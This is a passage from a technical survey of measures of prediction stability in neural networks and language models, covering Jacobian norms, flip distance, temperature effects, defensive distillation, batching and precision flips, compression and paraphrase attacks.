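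The near-tie at $p = 0.51$ has the lowest Jacobian norm and the lowest energy, but by far the shortest flip distance. Its output vectors are so close together that a perturbation hardly changes the probabilities, which keeps the norm and energy low. The flip distance is still short because the top class loses its lead as soon as its probability falls from 0.51 to 0.50.

This kind of disagreement has a limit. Multiplying the Jacobian norm by the flip distance cancels $D$ and leaves $(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is never more than 0.28. With two classes, a Jacobian norm of 1 therefore guarantees a flip within a distance of 0.28. A small norm does not guarantee that the nearest flip is far away, as the near-tie shows.

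### Log-probability lost at a flip

When two classes tie for first place, neither can have a probability above one half. If the top class started at probability $p$, its log-probability has therefore fallen by at least $\log 2p$ when it ties, which is 0.59 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.18 for $p = 0.6$. With two classes, the drop is exactly $\log 2p$. In the three-class example, the minimum drop is 0.37, and A's log-probability drops by 0.39 by the time A ties with B along the direction of steepest fall. If $p$ is one half or less, $\log 2p$ is zero or negative and gives no useful bound.

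A low enough perturbation energy rules out a flip on the grid. No step's loss can be negative, so if a token has probability 0.9 and its undivided perturbation energy is below 0.59, it must have remained the most probable token at every step.

The energy can be high even when no flip occurs. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens, a step of 8 lowers the confident prediction's top probability from 0.957 to 0.007, which gives a loss of 4.9. The token still ranks first because the other 999 tokens share the remaining probability almost equally.

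The number of classes $K$ sets a maximum for the loss at a flip. The tied class still has a probability of at least $1/K$, so it has lost at most $\log Kp$. By the convexity bound, it has also lost at least the distance times the Jacobian norm. Combining the two gives

$$\text{flip distance} \;\leq\; \frac{\log Kp}{\|\nabla_h \log p_k\|_2}$$

The same limit applies to the directional flip distance. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the numerator is at most 11.8. A top token with a Jacobian norm above 3 must therefore lose its lead within a distance of 4, the first step of the CCPS grid. This limit is much looser than the one for two classes, so the norm and the flip distance can disagree more in a language model.

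### Temperature

Dividing all logits by a temperature $T$, which is equivalent to dividing every output vector by $T$, changes the Jacobian norm and perturbation energy but not the flip distance. The table shows the three-class example at four temperatures. The energy steps run from 0.4 to 2.0 as before, and each temperature has its own direction of steepest fall.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Jacobian norm | Flip distance | Perturbation energy |
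|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.707 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.707 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.707 | 8.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.707 | 16.3 |

The Jacobian norm rises and then falls because temperature affects it in two ways. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, derive the gradient of the log-probability loss with respect to a network's last features. Its length can be written as

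$$\frac{1}{T}\,(1-p_k)\,\|w_k - \bar{w}_{-k}\|_2$$

where $p_k$ and the weighted average $\bar{w}_{-k}$ use the probabilities at temperature $T$. Lowering the temperature increases the factor $1/T$ but reduces $1-p_k$, the total probability of the other classes. At first the increase in $1/T$ matters more, and the norm reaches a maximum of about 0.40 near $T = 0.8$. Below that, the probability of the other classes shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T$ grows.

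At $T = 0.25$, the prediction appears about four times as stable as at $T = 1$ when measured by the norm, but about a quarter as stable when measured by the energy. The energy rises because most of the steps cross the boundary. Beyond it, A's loss is roughly B's lead divided by $T$, so it keeps growing as the temperature falls. The step of 0.4 stops short of the boundary, and its losses at the four temperatures are 0.13, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.14, which is the same pattern as the norm.

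The directional flip distance can depend on temperature when there are more than two classes. In the example with tokens X, Y and Z, it is 2 at $T = 1$. Raising the temperature to 4 gives Z more probability, which turns the direction of steepest fall towards Z. The directional flip distance then falls to 1.15, while the flip distance stays at 1. Rescaling the logits before computing the gradient could change epsilon-to-flip in CCPS in the same way.

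The vanishing gradient at low temperatures can make a network look robust when it is not. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an image classifier whose logits were so large that almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero. Projected gradient descent follows this gradient, so it was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, which does not change the classifier's decision on any image, the attack found many more successful perturbations.

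They proposed a different quantity for attacks to follow, the difference of logits ratio. For a correctly classified image, its size is the logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the three-class example this is 1/4 at every temperature. The ratio isn't a substitute for the flip distance, because it is also 1/4 in the altered version of the example, where A's output vector is (3, −4) and the flip distance is a quarter as long.

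The same problem probably affects one of Xuan and colleagues' main results. They trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures and tested them all at $T = 1$. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Training temperature | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under projected gradient descent | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0% | 19% |
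| 10 | 95% | 1% | 40% |
| 30 | 95% | 91% | 43% |
| 100 | 95% | 94% | 37% |

Xuan and colleagues conclude that high training temperatures make networks more robust, and argue that testing at $T = 1$ avoids weakening the attack's gradients. But a network trained at $T = 100$ can learn logits a hundred times as large. A margin of 5 during training then becomes 500 in the test, and $e^{-500}$ is too small for the number formats networks normally use. The Carlini–Wagner attack compares logits directly, so it doesn't depend on these tiny probabilities. Its success means that at most 37% of the images have a flip distance above the limit for the network trained at $T = 100$. The increase from 19% to 37% may be a real improvement, but the increase from 0% to 94% is weak evidence about flip distance.

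### Units

Multiplying every hidden state by a constant $c$ and dividing every output vector by $c$ leaves all predictions unchanged, but it multiplies flip distances by $c$ and divides the Jacobian norm by $c$. Perturbation energy also changes, because a step of fixed size is now a different fraction of the hidden state.

Flip distance also depends on the scale of the inputs. For the same network and images, it is 255 times as large when pixel values run from 0 to 255 as when they run from 0 to 1.

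Dividing the flip distance by the length of the hidden state removes the effect of scaling it by a single constant, as does multiplying the Jacobian norm by that length. Setting the step sizes as fractions of that length does the same for perturbation energy. These corrections don't help if different coordinates have different units. The next table shows three versions of the three-class example that give identical predictions because the output vectors change to compensate for the change in the hidden state.

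| | Original | Both coordinates × 10 | Second coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (2, 1) | (20, 10) | (2, 10) |
| Jacobian norm | 0.39 | 0.039 | 0.29 |
| Flip distance | 0.71 | 7.07 | 1.00 |
| Perturbation energy, five steps up to 2 | 4.4 | 0.25 | 3.1 |
| Jacobian norm × length of hidden state | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.99 |
| Flip distance ÷ length of hidden state | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

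Stretching only the second coordinate increases the flip distance but reduces its ratio to the length of the hidden state. The prediction is then more stable as measured by the distance but less stable as measured by the ratio, although the model's behaviour on text is unchanged.

A more thorough normalization uses the natural variation of the hidden states. One can compute each logit gap over a large sample of texts, find its standard deviation, and replace the flip distance with

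$$\min_{j \neq k} \frac{z_k - z_j}{\mathrm{sd}(z_k - z_j)}$$

This is the flip distance in coordinates where the hidden states vary equally in every direction. It depends only on logits, so changing units cannot affect it, but the choice of texts can.

Flip distances need normalization when they are compared across models, because a cutoff such as "flips before a distance of 8" has no fixed meaning from one model to another. Within one model, a change of units multiplies every flip distance by the same constant, so the ranking of predictions stays the same. A classifier like the one in CCPS can also learn the typical scale of the model it was trained on.

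### An invariant measure

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, criticize the Jacobian norm for its dependence on units and propose an influence measure that avoids it. They compare the change in a chosen quantity, such as a class's log-probability, with the change in the whole predictive distribution. The influence measure is the largest possible ratio of the squared changes for very small perturbations. For the log-probability of class $k$, with gradient $g_k$, it is

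$$g_k^\top F^{+} g_k$$

Here $F$ is the input Fisher information and $F^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions where perturbations have an effect. A change of units alters the gradient and $F$ in ways that cancel, so the value stays the same. Shu and Zhu prove that this holds for any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so one can use the value to compare perturbations of pixels with perturbations of a network's weights.

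This invariance has a price. With two classes, the measure is exactly $(1-p)/p$, and $D$ has dropped out. The same is true with more classes if small perturbations can move the predictive distribution in every possible direction. The largest ratio then comes from lowering the chosen class's log-probability and raising all the others equally. If the chosen class loses a small amount $a$, the others must each gain $ap/(1-p)$ to keep the total probability at 1. The average squared change is

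$$p\,a^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{ap}{1-p}\right)^2 = \frac{p\,a^2}{1-p}$$

Dividing $a^2$ by this gives $(1-p)/p$, the odds against the class. The influence measure is 0.39 in both the three-class example and the altered version, where the Jacobian norm is four times as large. The influence measure removes the effect of the units along with that of the output vectors.

An image has far more pixels than a ten-class network has classes, so perturbing the whole image will normally meet this condition. This affects how to interpret one of the experiments. Shu and Zhu created 3,000 artificial outliers by overlaying pairs of handwritten digits and labelling each image at random with one of its two digits. They added 2,700 of these to a training set of 54,000 ordinary images, then tried to find them with the influence measure and with the Jacobian norm.

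The influence measure and the Jacobian norm had almost identical ROC curves, but the influence measure did much better on precision and recall, which depend more on how many ordinary images are flagged by mistake. If the influence measure reduces to the odds against the label, it ranks images as the label's probability would, so in this experiment a low probability was a better sign of an outlier than a high Jacobian norm.

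The influence measure is more informative when the perturbations are restricted. Shu and Zhu also computed it for single pixels, which can move the distribution in only one direction, or three for a colour pixel. They used the results to find vulnerable places in an image, and in two examples, changing the highest-scoring pixel changed the network's prediction.

For a classifier with few classes, the calculation takes about as much work as finding the largest eigenvalue of $F$. At the final hidden state of a language model, the gradients are easy to obtain, but Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 of them. Building the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix $F$ directly takes thousands of times as many multiplications as computing the logits, and each new hidden state needs a new matrix. The hidden state also has too few entries to move the distribution in every direction. The influence measure can therefore be lower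 than the odds against the token, and it depends on the output vectors.

### Correlations in trained networks

Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry matters*, compared a local measure with a distance for text classifiers that are now old. They calculated the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher information for each of 500 sampled Yelp reviews, then used a binary search to find the smallest step along the corresponding eigenvector that flipped the label between positive and negative.

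| Classifier | Correlation of largest eigenvalue with distance to a flip | Correlation of largest eigenvalue with success of word substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | −0.41 | 0.30 |
| FastText | −0.36 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | −0.39 | 0.38 |

The correlations are negative, as expected, since a more sensitive prediction should flip at a shorter distance. They are only moderate, and the eigenvalue accounts for about 13% to 17% of the variation in distance. The reported p-values are more consistent with a sample of about 1,000 reviews than with one of 500, but this discrepancy does not affect the strength of the relationship.

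The search covered only one direction, so it measured a directional flip distance. Perfect agreement would be unlikely even if that direction always led to the nearest boundary. With two classes and a linear output layer, the largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)D^2$. This is 1.44 for the prediction above with $p = 0.9$ and $D = 4$, and 0.24 for the one with $p = 0.6$ and $D = 1$. The first prediction therefore has both the larger eigenvalue and the longer flip distance. Distance also falls nonlinearly as the eigenvalue rises, so an ordinary correlation coefficient understates the relationship.

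For the word substitutions, Datta and colleagues sampled 1,000 reviews and replaced about 10% of the words at a time with words with similar vectors. Reviews with larger eigenvalues changed label more often, so a measure of infinitesimal changes was somewhat useful for predicting the effect of discrete ones.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, found a closer relationship between the logit margin and the input's flip distance. If all output vectors are equally far apart, the margin is proportional to the flip distance at the final hidden state. This proportionality need not hold at the input, but for image networks trained to resist attacks, the margin and the input's flip distance were strongly correlated, with coefficients of up to 0.86. The correlation was much weaker for two of the CIFAR-10 networks, so one would have to check each network before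 substituting its margin for the flip distance.

The margin is a less dependable guide to the Jacobian norm, because its correlation with the token constraint bound changed sign between the two prompt sets Liu and colleagues tested.

### Comparison of the measures

The table assumes a perturbation of the final hidden state and a linear output layer.

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
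| Jacobian norm | How fast one class's probability starts to change | A nearby boundary, if the probabilities change slowly or the top class is close to certain | Temperature and units |
| Flip distance | The nearest change of top class in any direction | Changes in probability that leave the top class in place | Units |
| Directional flip distance | The first change of top class along one line | Nearer boundaries in other directions | Units, and temperature if there are more than two classes |
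| Perturbation energy | The total loss of log-probability, including losses after a flip | Where the flip occurs, and whether there is one | Temperature, units and the choice of steps |
| Influence measure | Change in one log-probability relative to change in the whole distribution | The size of perturbation needed for any given change | Temperature, and which perturbations are allowed |

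## What the measures show about robustness

A prediction can be robust to one kind of change but not to another, so calling it robust requires saying which kind is meant. An attacker who knows the network can choose the worst possible change to the input within a size limit. Sensor noise changes the input at random, and rewording changes a text while keeping its meaning. Rounding error in the computation shifts the logits slightly even when the input stays the same.

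The flip distance at the input directly describes the worst case. The logit margin is the natural measure for numerical error, since rounding shifts the logits slightly. Random noise and rewording are harder to relate to the measures, because their effect depends on the direction of the change.

### From a small Jacobian norm to robustness

A small Jacobian norm is a sign of robustness only if the norm stays small over the whole range of perturbations, the top class has a large enough lead, and the norm is small because the logits change slowly. Researchers often treat a small norm as a sign of robustness because a small perturbation should not change the top class if the probabilities change slowly.

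The slope can change a short distance from the point where it is measured. Suppose a network with one input and two classes gives its top class a lead of $2 - 10\max(0,\, x - 0.1)$ logits, which a single ReLU unit can produce. At $x = 0$ the lead is 2 and the gradient is exactly zero. Beyond $x = 0.1$ the lead falls by 10 per unit of distance, and the top class changes at $x = 0.3$. A gradient measured at one point cannot rule this out, but a limit on the slope over the whole range, such as a Lipschitz constant, would. By the convexity bound, the norm at the final hidden state always overstates robustness to larger steps in the direction of steepest fall.

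Even if the slope stays small, a small perturbation can flip a prediction that starts next to a boundary. The near-tie in the two-class table above, with a top probability of 0.51, had both the smallest Jacobian norm and the shortest flip distance of the four predictions. The linear estimate of flip distance is a better starting point than the norm alone because it also accounts for the margin, which it divides by the slope of the logit gap.

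The Jacobian norm can also be small just because the top probability is close to 1. In the three-class example, lowering the temperature made the norm small without moving the decision boundary.

The argument is more reliable in reverse, since a large enough Jacobian norm at the final hidden state guarantees a nearby flip.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a vanishing gradient is defensive distillation, a method that Papernot and colleagues proposed to protect image classifiers from attack. It has four steps:

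1. Train a network with all logits divided by a temperature $T$.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to the training images at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network without the division.

In early results, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the decision boundaries had hardly moved.

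Training at temperature $T$ makes the logits about $T$ times as large, which causes the rounding problem described above. With $T = 100$, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network, and the gradient of the training loss usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Several existing attacks followed this gradient, so when it was zero they left the image unchanged.

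Carlini and Wagner's attack uses differences between logits, which don't vanish. It changed the label of every image they tried on the distilled networks, with perturbations about as large as those needed on an ordinary network or slightly larger. An older attack also worked again once they gave it a logit-based objective. Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of only −0.05 between the temperature and the average size of a successful perturbation. Over the same range, the success rate of an earlier attack had fallen from 91% to 0.5%.

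They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They perturbed images until an ordinary network preferred the wrong class by a set margin in the logits, then tried the perturbed images on the distilled network. With a margin of 40, all of them transferred. A margin of about 20 was enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation may have made a small difference.

Rounding doesn't explain every failed attack. The fast gradient sign method still did badly against the distilled network after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ to restore the gradient, and they could not explain why.

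A Jacobian norm computed through the softmax would rate a distilled network as almost perfectly stable. Directional flip distance and perturbation energy, as CCPS defines them, would also fail when the gradient is zero, because they need a direction, which comes from dividing the gradient by its length. The exact flip distance at the final hidden state would be unaffected.

### Jacobian regularization

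Training a network to have a small Jacobian norm might still make it more robust, even though a small norm is at best a partial sign of robustness. Hoffman and colleagues trace the idea to a 1991 method by Drucker and LeCun that penalized the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio proposed penalizing the full Jacobian as a defence against attacks, but thought this required too much computation and penalized each layer's Jacobian instead. The random projections described earlier avoid most of that computation.

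For a batch $B$ of training images, Hoffman and colleagues minimize

$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \|J(x)\|_F^2$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary training loss and $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the image. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01. Since the penalty applies to logits, the network cannot reduce it by saturating the softmax. For a linear classifier, $J$ is just the weight matrix, and the penalty becomes weight decay, the common practice of penalizing large weights.

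The penalty was compared with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The accuracies and Jacobian norms are for test images.

| Training method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
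| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty reduced the norm about thirtyfold on both datasets. It did not lower accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, but lowered it by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Dropout raised both accuracy and the norm on CIFAR-10, so training methods that improve accuracy do not always reduce the norm.

Hoffman and colleagues infer from the smaller norm that the boundaries moved away from the images. This doesn't follow from the norm alone, because dividing every logit by 30 would reduce it just as much and leave the boundaries in place. Their attack results are better evidence that the boundaries moved. On MNIST, the networks trained with the penalty resisted random noise, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack better than networks trained with weight decay or dropout. The Carlini–Wagner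 attack compares logits directly, so vanishing probabilities probably don't explain why it was less successful against the networks trained with the penalty.

Hoffman and colleagues found similar gains on CIFAR-10 against random noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The results for projected gradient descent were mixed when they combined the penalty with training on adversarial examples and used strong perturbations. They suggest that projected gradient descent overestimates the distance to the boundary, in which case its results would be less informative about the flip distance. They had also chosen $\lambda$ partly for good performance under random noise, so the noise results are somewhat less independent. When they tried defensive distillation in a side experiment, the network seemed robust until they changed the temperature used in the attack, a failure that Carlini and Wagner had already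 described.

### Random noise and chosen perturbations

An image classifier can give the same answer under heavy random noise and still change it after a tiny chosen perturbation, mostly for geometric reasons. In $d$ dimensions, a random perturbation of length $\eta$ is spread over all of them, so its component in any one direction is typically only about $\eta/\sqrt{d}$. To cross a flat boundary at flip distance $r$, a perturbation must have a component of at least $r$ toward the boundary. For 1% of random perturbations to cross it, their length has to be about $0.43\sqrt{d}\,r$. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 dimensions, that is about 12 times the flip distance.

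In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that the ratio grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ for every linear classifier with two classes. They also measured the ratio on images of the digits 4 and 5, scaled to length 1. For a linear classifier, the average flip distance was 0.08, and random perturbations had to reach a length of 0.97 before 1% of them changed the label. The ratio is therefore 12, as the approximation predicts. For classifiers with quadratic and cubic boundaries, the ratios were about 11 and 10.

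One of their examples shows that perfect accuracy does not prevent this. Each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixel values, without using the direction of the line, so a slight change in brightness flips its answer. With 2,500 pixels, random noise has to be at least 15 times as large as that change to flip even 1% of the answers.

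Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a limit on the chance that random sampling will reveal a nearby boundary. If the boundary is flat and at distance $r$, and one draws a point at random from a ball of radius $\eta$ around the input, the probability that the point lies across the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{\eta^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

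A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. With noise up to ten times the flip distance, the limit is about one in ten million.

For each image, a small successful attack was found first, and then 2,000 random perturbations were tried in balls 2, 5 and 10 times as large. The CIFAR-10 classifiers distinguished only two classes at a time, while the ImageNet network distinguished a thousand.

| Images | Maximum size of noise relative to attack | Images with at least one flip |
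|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 41% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 10 | 2.5% |

Most images did not flip under noise several times as large as the attack, and this resistance was stronger for ImageNet's larger images. If the boundaries were flat, each try would have a one in ten million chance of causing a flip, so 2,000 tries would reveal a flip in at most about 0.02% of images. The figure of 41% is far higher, so either the boundaries curve around the images or the attacks were larger than the true flip distance for many of them.

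Sutton and colleagues also trained networks on images with added random noise. This did not make the networks much less vulnerable to attacks, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

High dimension doesn't protect a classifier from all random noise. If noise changes each pixel by a fixed typical amount, its length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, which cancels the protection. The protection also disappears if the decision boundaries get closer to the images at the same rate as the dimension increases.

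When a measure samples random directions, recording changes in log-probability is more useful than counting flips. Counting flips is a very inefficient way to estimate a flip distance, because almost no sample crosses the boundary until the noise is many times larger than necessary. A random step changes the log-probability by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as an equally long step along the gradient, but a program can measure this small change and scale it up. Wen and colleagues used this approach to estimate a Jacobian norm from 20 noise samples per response. The estimate still describes only the slope, so it has the same weaknesses as a norm computed from the gradient.

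### Flips from batching and number formats

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A language model's server often processes several requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits. If the two highest logits are close enough, they swap places and the model emits a different token. No one chooses these perturbations, and they occur in ordinary use, so they are a natural test of how much the logit margin matters.

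Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same passages individually and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 next-token decisions, while running the passages individually a second time changed none. All 62 flips occurred where the logit margin was below 0.05, which was true of only 4.3% of the decisions. More than 95% of these small-margin decisions still stayed the same, because a flip also required a perturbation that was large enough and in the right direction.

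A separate test on one type of graphics processor compared three number formats. The middle columns of the table show how much batching changed the gap between the two highest logits.

| Format | Standard deviation of change | 99.9th percentile of change | Flips in 32,640 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

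Bfloat16 has three fewer bits of precision than float16, so its rounding steps are eight times as large. The standard deviation and 99.9th percentile of the perturbation were also about eight times as large. None of the eight other properties tested, such as the position in the text or the size of the activations, changed the scale of the perturbation by more than about 40%.

A flip rate of zero can result from the choice of test inputs. For one version of the model in bfloat16, batching changed about half of the logit gaps when the passages were 256 tokens long, but none when they were 512 tokens long. Anyone who tested only the longer passages would wrongly conclude that batching has no effect.

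Flips can affect many answers even when few tokens flip. At a rate of 62 flips in 32,640 tokens, a 300-token answer would have about a 43% chance of at least one flip, if flips were independent. After a flip, the model predicts every later token from a different text.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured this effect by running models in bfloat16 and float16 on the same hardware. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, the two formats gave different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts. TinyLlama's outputs differed on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. The median margin where they first diverged was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the top two logits were exactly equal in bfloat16. At comparable positions where the outputs agreed, the median margin was 5.9.

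Outputs with different text can still produce the same result. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both formats 26% of the time, but the two versions had the same test outcome 98% of the time. On mathematics problems, switching formats changed whether the same model's final answer was correct for 19% of prompts. A token's flip distance does not measure whether the alternative token leads to an equivalent answer.

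Du and colleagues also recomputed the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the margin fell below 0.001. This affected about 1% of tokens and raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. Recomputing only the top two logits worked equally well. Extending the 32-bit calculation to earlier layers reduced agreement from 63% to 44%, so more precision in part of a network does not necessarily make two versions agree more often. The method stopped helping with batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

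Multiplying all logits by a constant increased every margin but did not affect agreement between formats. Scaling preserves the order of the logits in each format, so two formats that disagree still disagree afterwards. A margin is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the perturbation.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to increase the margins through training instead. They added a penalty whenever the gap between the model's top two logits was less than twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured change. The factor of two accounts for the case where the top logit falls and the second rises by that amount. On mathematics problems, the training reduced token flips by 35% and cut the share of answers that differed between batch sizes from 54% to 38%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and it fell more when the target margin was larger.

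The flips that remained had the same median margin as before, 0.125. Training made small margins rarer but did not make the model less sensitive at any given margin. An earlier version of the penalty rewarded the lead of the correct token instead of the lead of the model's own choice. This unintentionally reduced the median margin from 1.125 to 0.625, because it raised correct tokens from lower ranks until they nearly tied with the top token.

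### Flips from compression

Compressing a model, for example by removing some of its weights or storing them with fewer digits, causes larger changes than rounding does. Developers often report the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions, which measures how far the whole distribution moves. Whether the top token changes also depends on the margins.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, combines the two. Suppose that 2% of a model's decisions have a margin below 0.1, with margins spread evenly over that range. If compression changes every margin by 0.1, increasing half of them and reducing the other half, about 1% of the decisions will flip. In general, the flip rate is about half the average change in the margin times $\rho$, the density of margins near zero. The average change is proportional to the square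 root of the KL divergence, because the divergence grows with the square of a small perturbation. This gives

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho A}{\sqrt{2}}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $A$ describes how much of the change in the distribution affects the gap between the top two tokens.

Felicio tested the relationship on 802 altered copies of 19 models, using nine kinds of alteration. For a given model and set of texts, all nine followed nearly the same curve, with average deviations of at most 5.5%. The relationship holds up to a KL divergence of about 0.25, which includes most models compressed to 4 bits per weight. Beyond that, flips become more common than the square root predicts.

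For each type of compression, $A$ was also close to its value for random noise in the weights. Compression therefore affects the margins much as a random perturbation does, so a classifier's resistance to compression is weak evidence of its resistance to an attack.

The conversion from KL divergence to flips varied about fourfold across models and texts, mainly because the reported divergence is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. If every token has a divergence of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If a quarter of the tokens have a divergence of 0.04 and the rest have none, the average divergence is still 0.01, but the average square root is 0.05, so there should be half as many flips.

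Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to a small perturbation. The ratio of the flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the altered models. When two compressed models from different settings had clearly different flip rates, ranking them by KL divergence gave the wrong order 11% of the time, compared with 1% for total variation. The ratio was less stable on computer code, where it fell below one for two of the newer models.

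### From the hidden state to the input

CCPS perturbs the final hidden state, but users and attackers change the input. A large flip distance at the last layer is little protection if the earlier layers turn a small input change into a large change in the hidden state. With $M$ again standing for the Jacobian of the hidden state with respect to the input, the top class $k$ and a rival $j$ tie, to first order, at an input distance of

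$$\frac{z_k - z_j}{\|M^\top (w_k - w_j)\|_2}$$

Without $M^\top$, this is the formula for the hidden state.

In the three-class example, suppose the input is (2, 0.1) and an earlier layer multiplies its second entry by 10. The hidden state is (2, 1) as before, with a flip distance of 0.707, but the flip distance at the input is only 0.0995. The perturbation (−0.0099, 0.0990) moves the hidden state to (1.99, 1.99), where A and B tie. We can't detect this amplification from the hidden state, the logits or the output vectors.

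The length of the input change is a poor measure of a paraphrase's size, because a paraphrase can replace many words without changing the meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a second network that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. They measure a paraphrase's size by how far it moves the sentence's vector. An attacker tries to change the target classifier's prediction while keeping this distance within a budget $\eta$.

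They describe small changes in wording with a vector $u$, treating them as continuous. Let $J_M$ be the Jacobian of the target classifier's hidden state with respect to $u$, let $J_P$ be the Jacobian of the second network's vector, and let $B = J_P^\top J_P$. With two classes, $\gamma$ is the flip distance at the hidden state and $w$ is the unit vector at right angles to the boundary. In the linear approximation, a flip is possible within the budget exactly when

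$$\eta\,\sqrt{\Sigma} > \gamma, \qquad \Sigma = w^\top J_M B^{-1} J_M^\top w$$

$\sqrt{\Sigma}$ is the farthest a paraphrase can move the hidden state towards the boundary per unit of budget. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is therefore $\gamma/\sqrt{\Sigma}$. If we measure the input change by its ordinary length instead, $B$ becomes the identity matrix and this ratio reduces to the input distance above.

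The true response is not linear, so the conditions for a flip include an error term $r$, the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. This error grows roughly with the square of the budget. A flip is possible if $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma}$ exceeds $\gamma + r$ and impossible if it is below $\gamma - r$. Both conditions apply to the continuous model of wording, so a flip may occur at a point that corresponds to no real sentence.

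Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the condition on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They used 190 sentences that it classified correctly and calculated the sensitivities once with artificial mixtures of tokens and once with up to 40 generated paraphrases per sentence. Because FinBERT has three classes, they applied the two-class formula to the correct class and its closest rival.

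The most sensitive direction of the hidden state was mostly irrelevant to the label. The largest possible squared movement of the hidden state was typically about 110 times the squared movement towards the boundary with token mixtures, and about 30 times with paraphrases. A limit on how much the earlier layers amplify changes in any direction would therefore greatly underestimate this classifier's robustness, which depends on how much those layers amplify changes towards the boundary.

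The predicted budget ranked sentences fairly well. It had an AUROC of 0.91 for whether any paraphrase within a typical distance changed the label, and a rank correlation of 0.58 with the distance of the closest paraphrase that did. But the sensitivities came from the same paraphrases whose effects they were meant to predict, so this was not a test on new paraphrases. The ranking also depends on $\gamma$ and $\Sigma$ together, so the result does not show how much the sensitivity adds to the hidden-state flip distance.

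The predicted budget was always smaller than the distance to the closest paraphrase that changed the label. This is partly built into the calculation, because if a paraphrase crosses the boundary with the closest rival, the linear model already contains a flip at that distance or less, apart from a small numerical correction. Saturation also contributes. With token mixtures, the linear prediction was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03, beyond which the hidden state moved less than predicted. The closest real paraphrases were much farther away, at about 0.25.

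Within the budgets tested, the linear condition predicted that 97% of sentences could flip, while a search through all the generated paraphrases found flips for about 39%. The linear model overestimates the effect of large changes, but the search also covered very little of the direction towards the boundary. The other 61% of sentences are therefore robust to the paraphrases searched, but may still flip under others.

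## What the measures show about calibration

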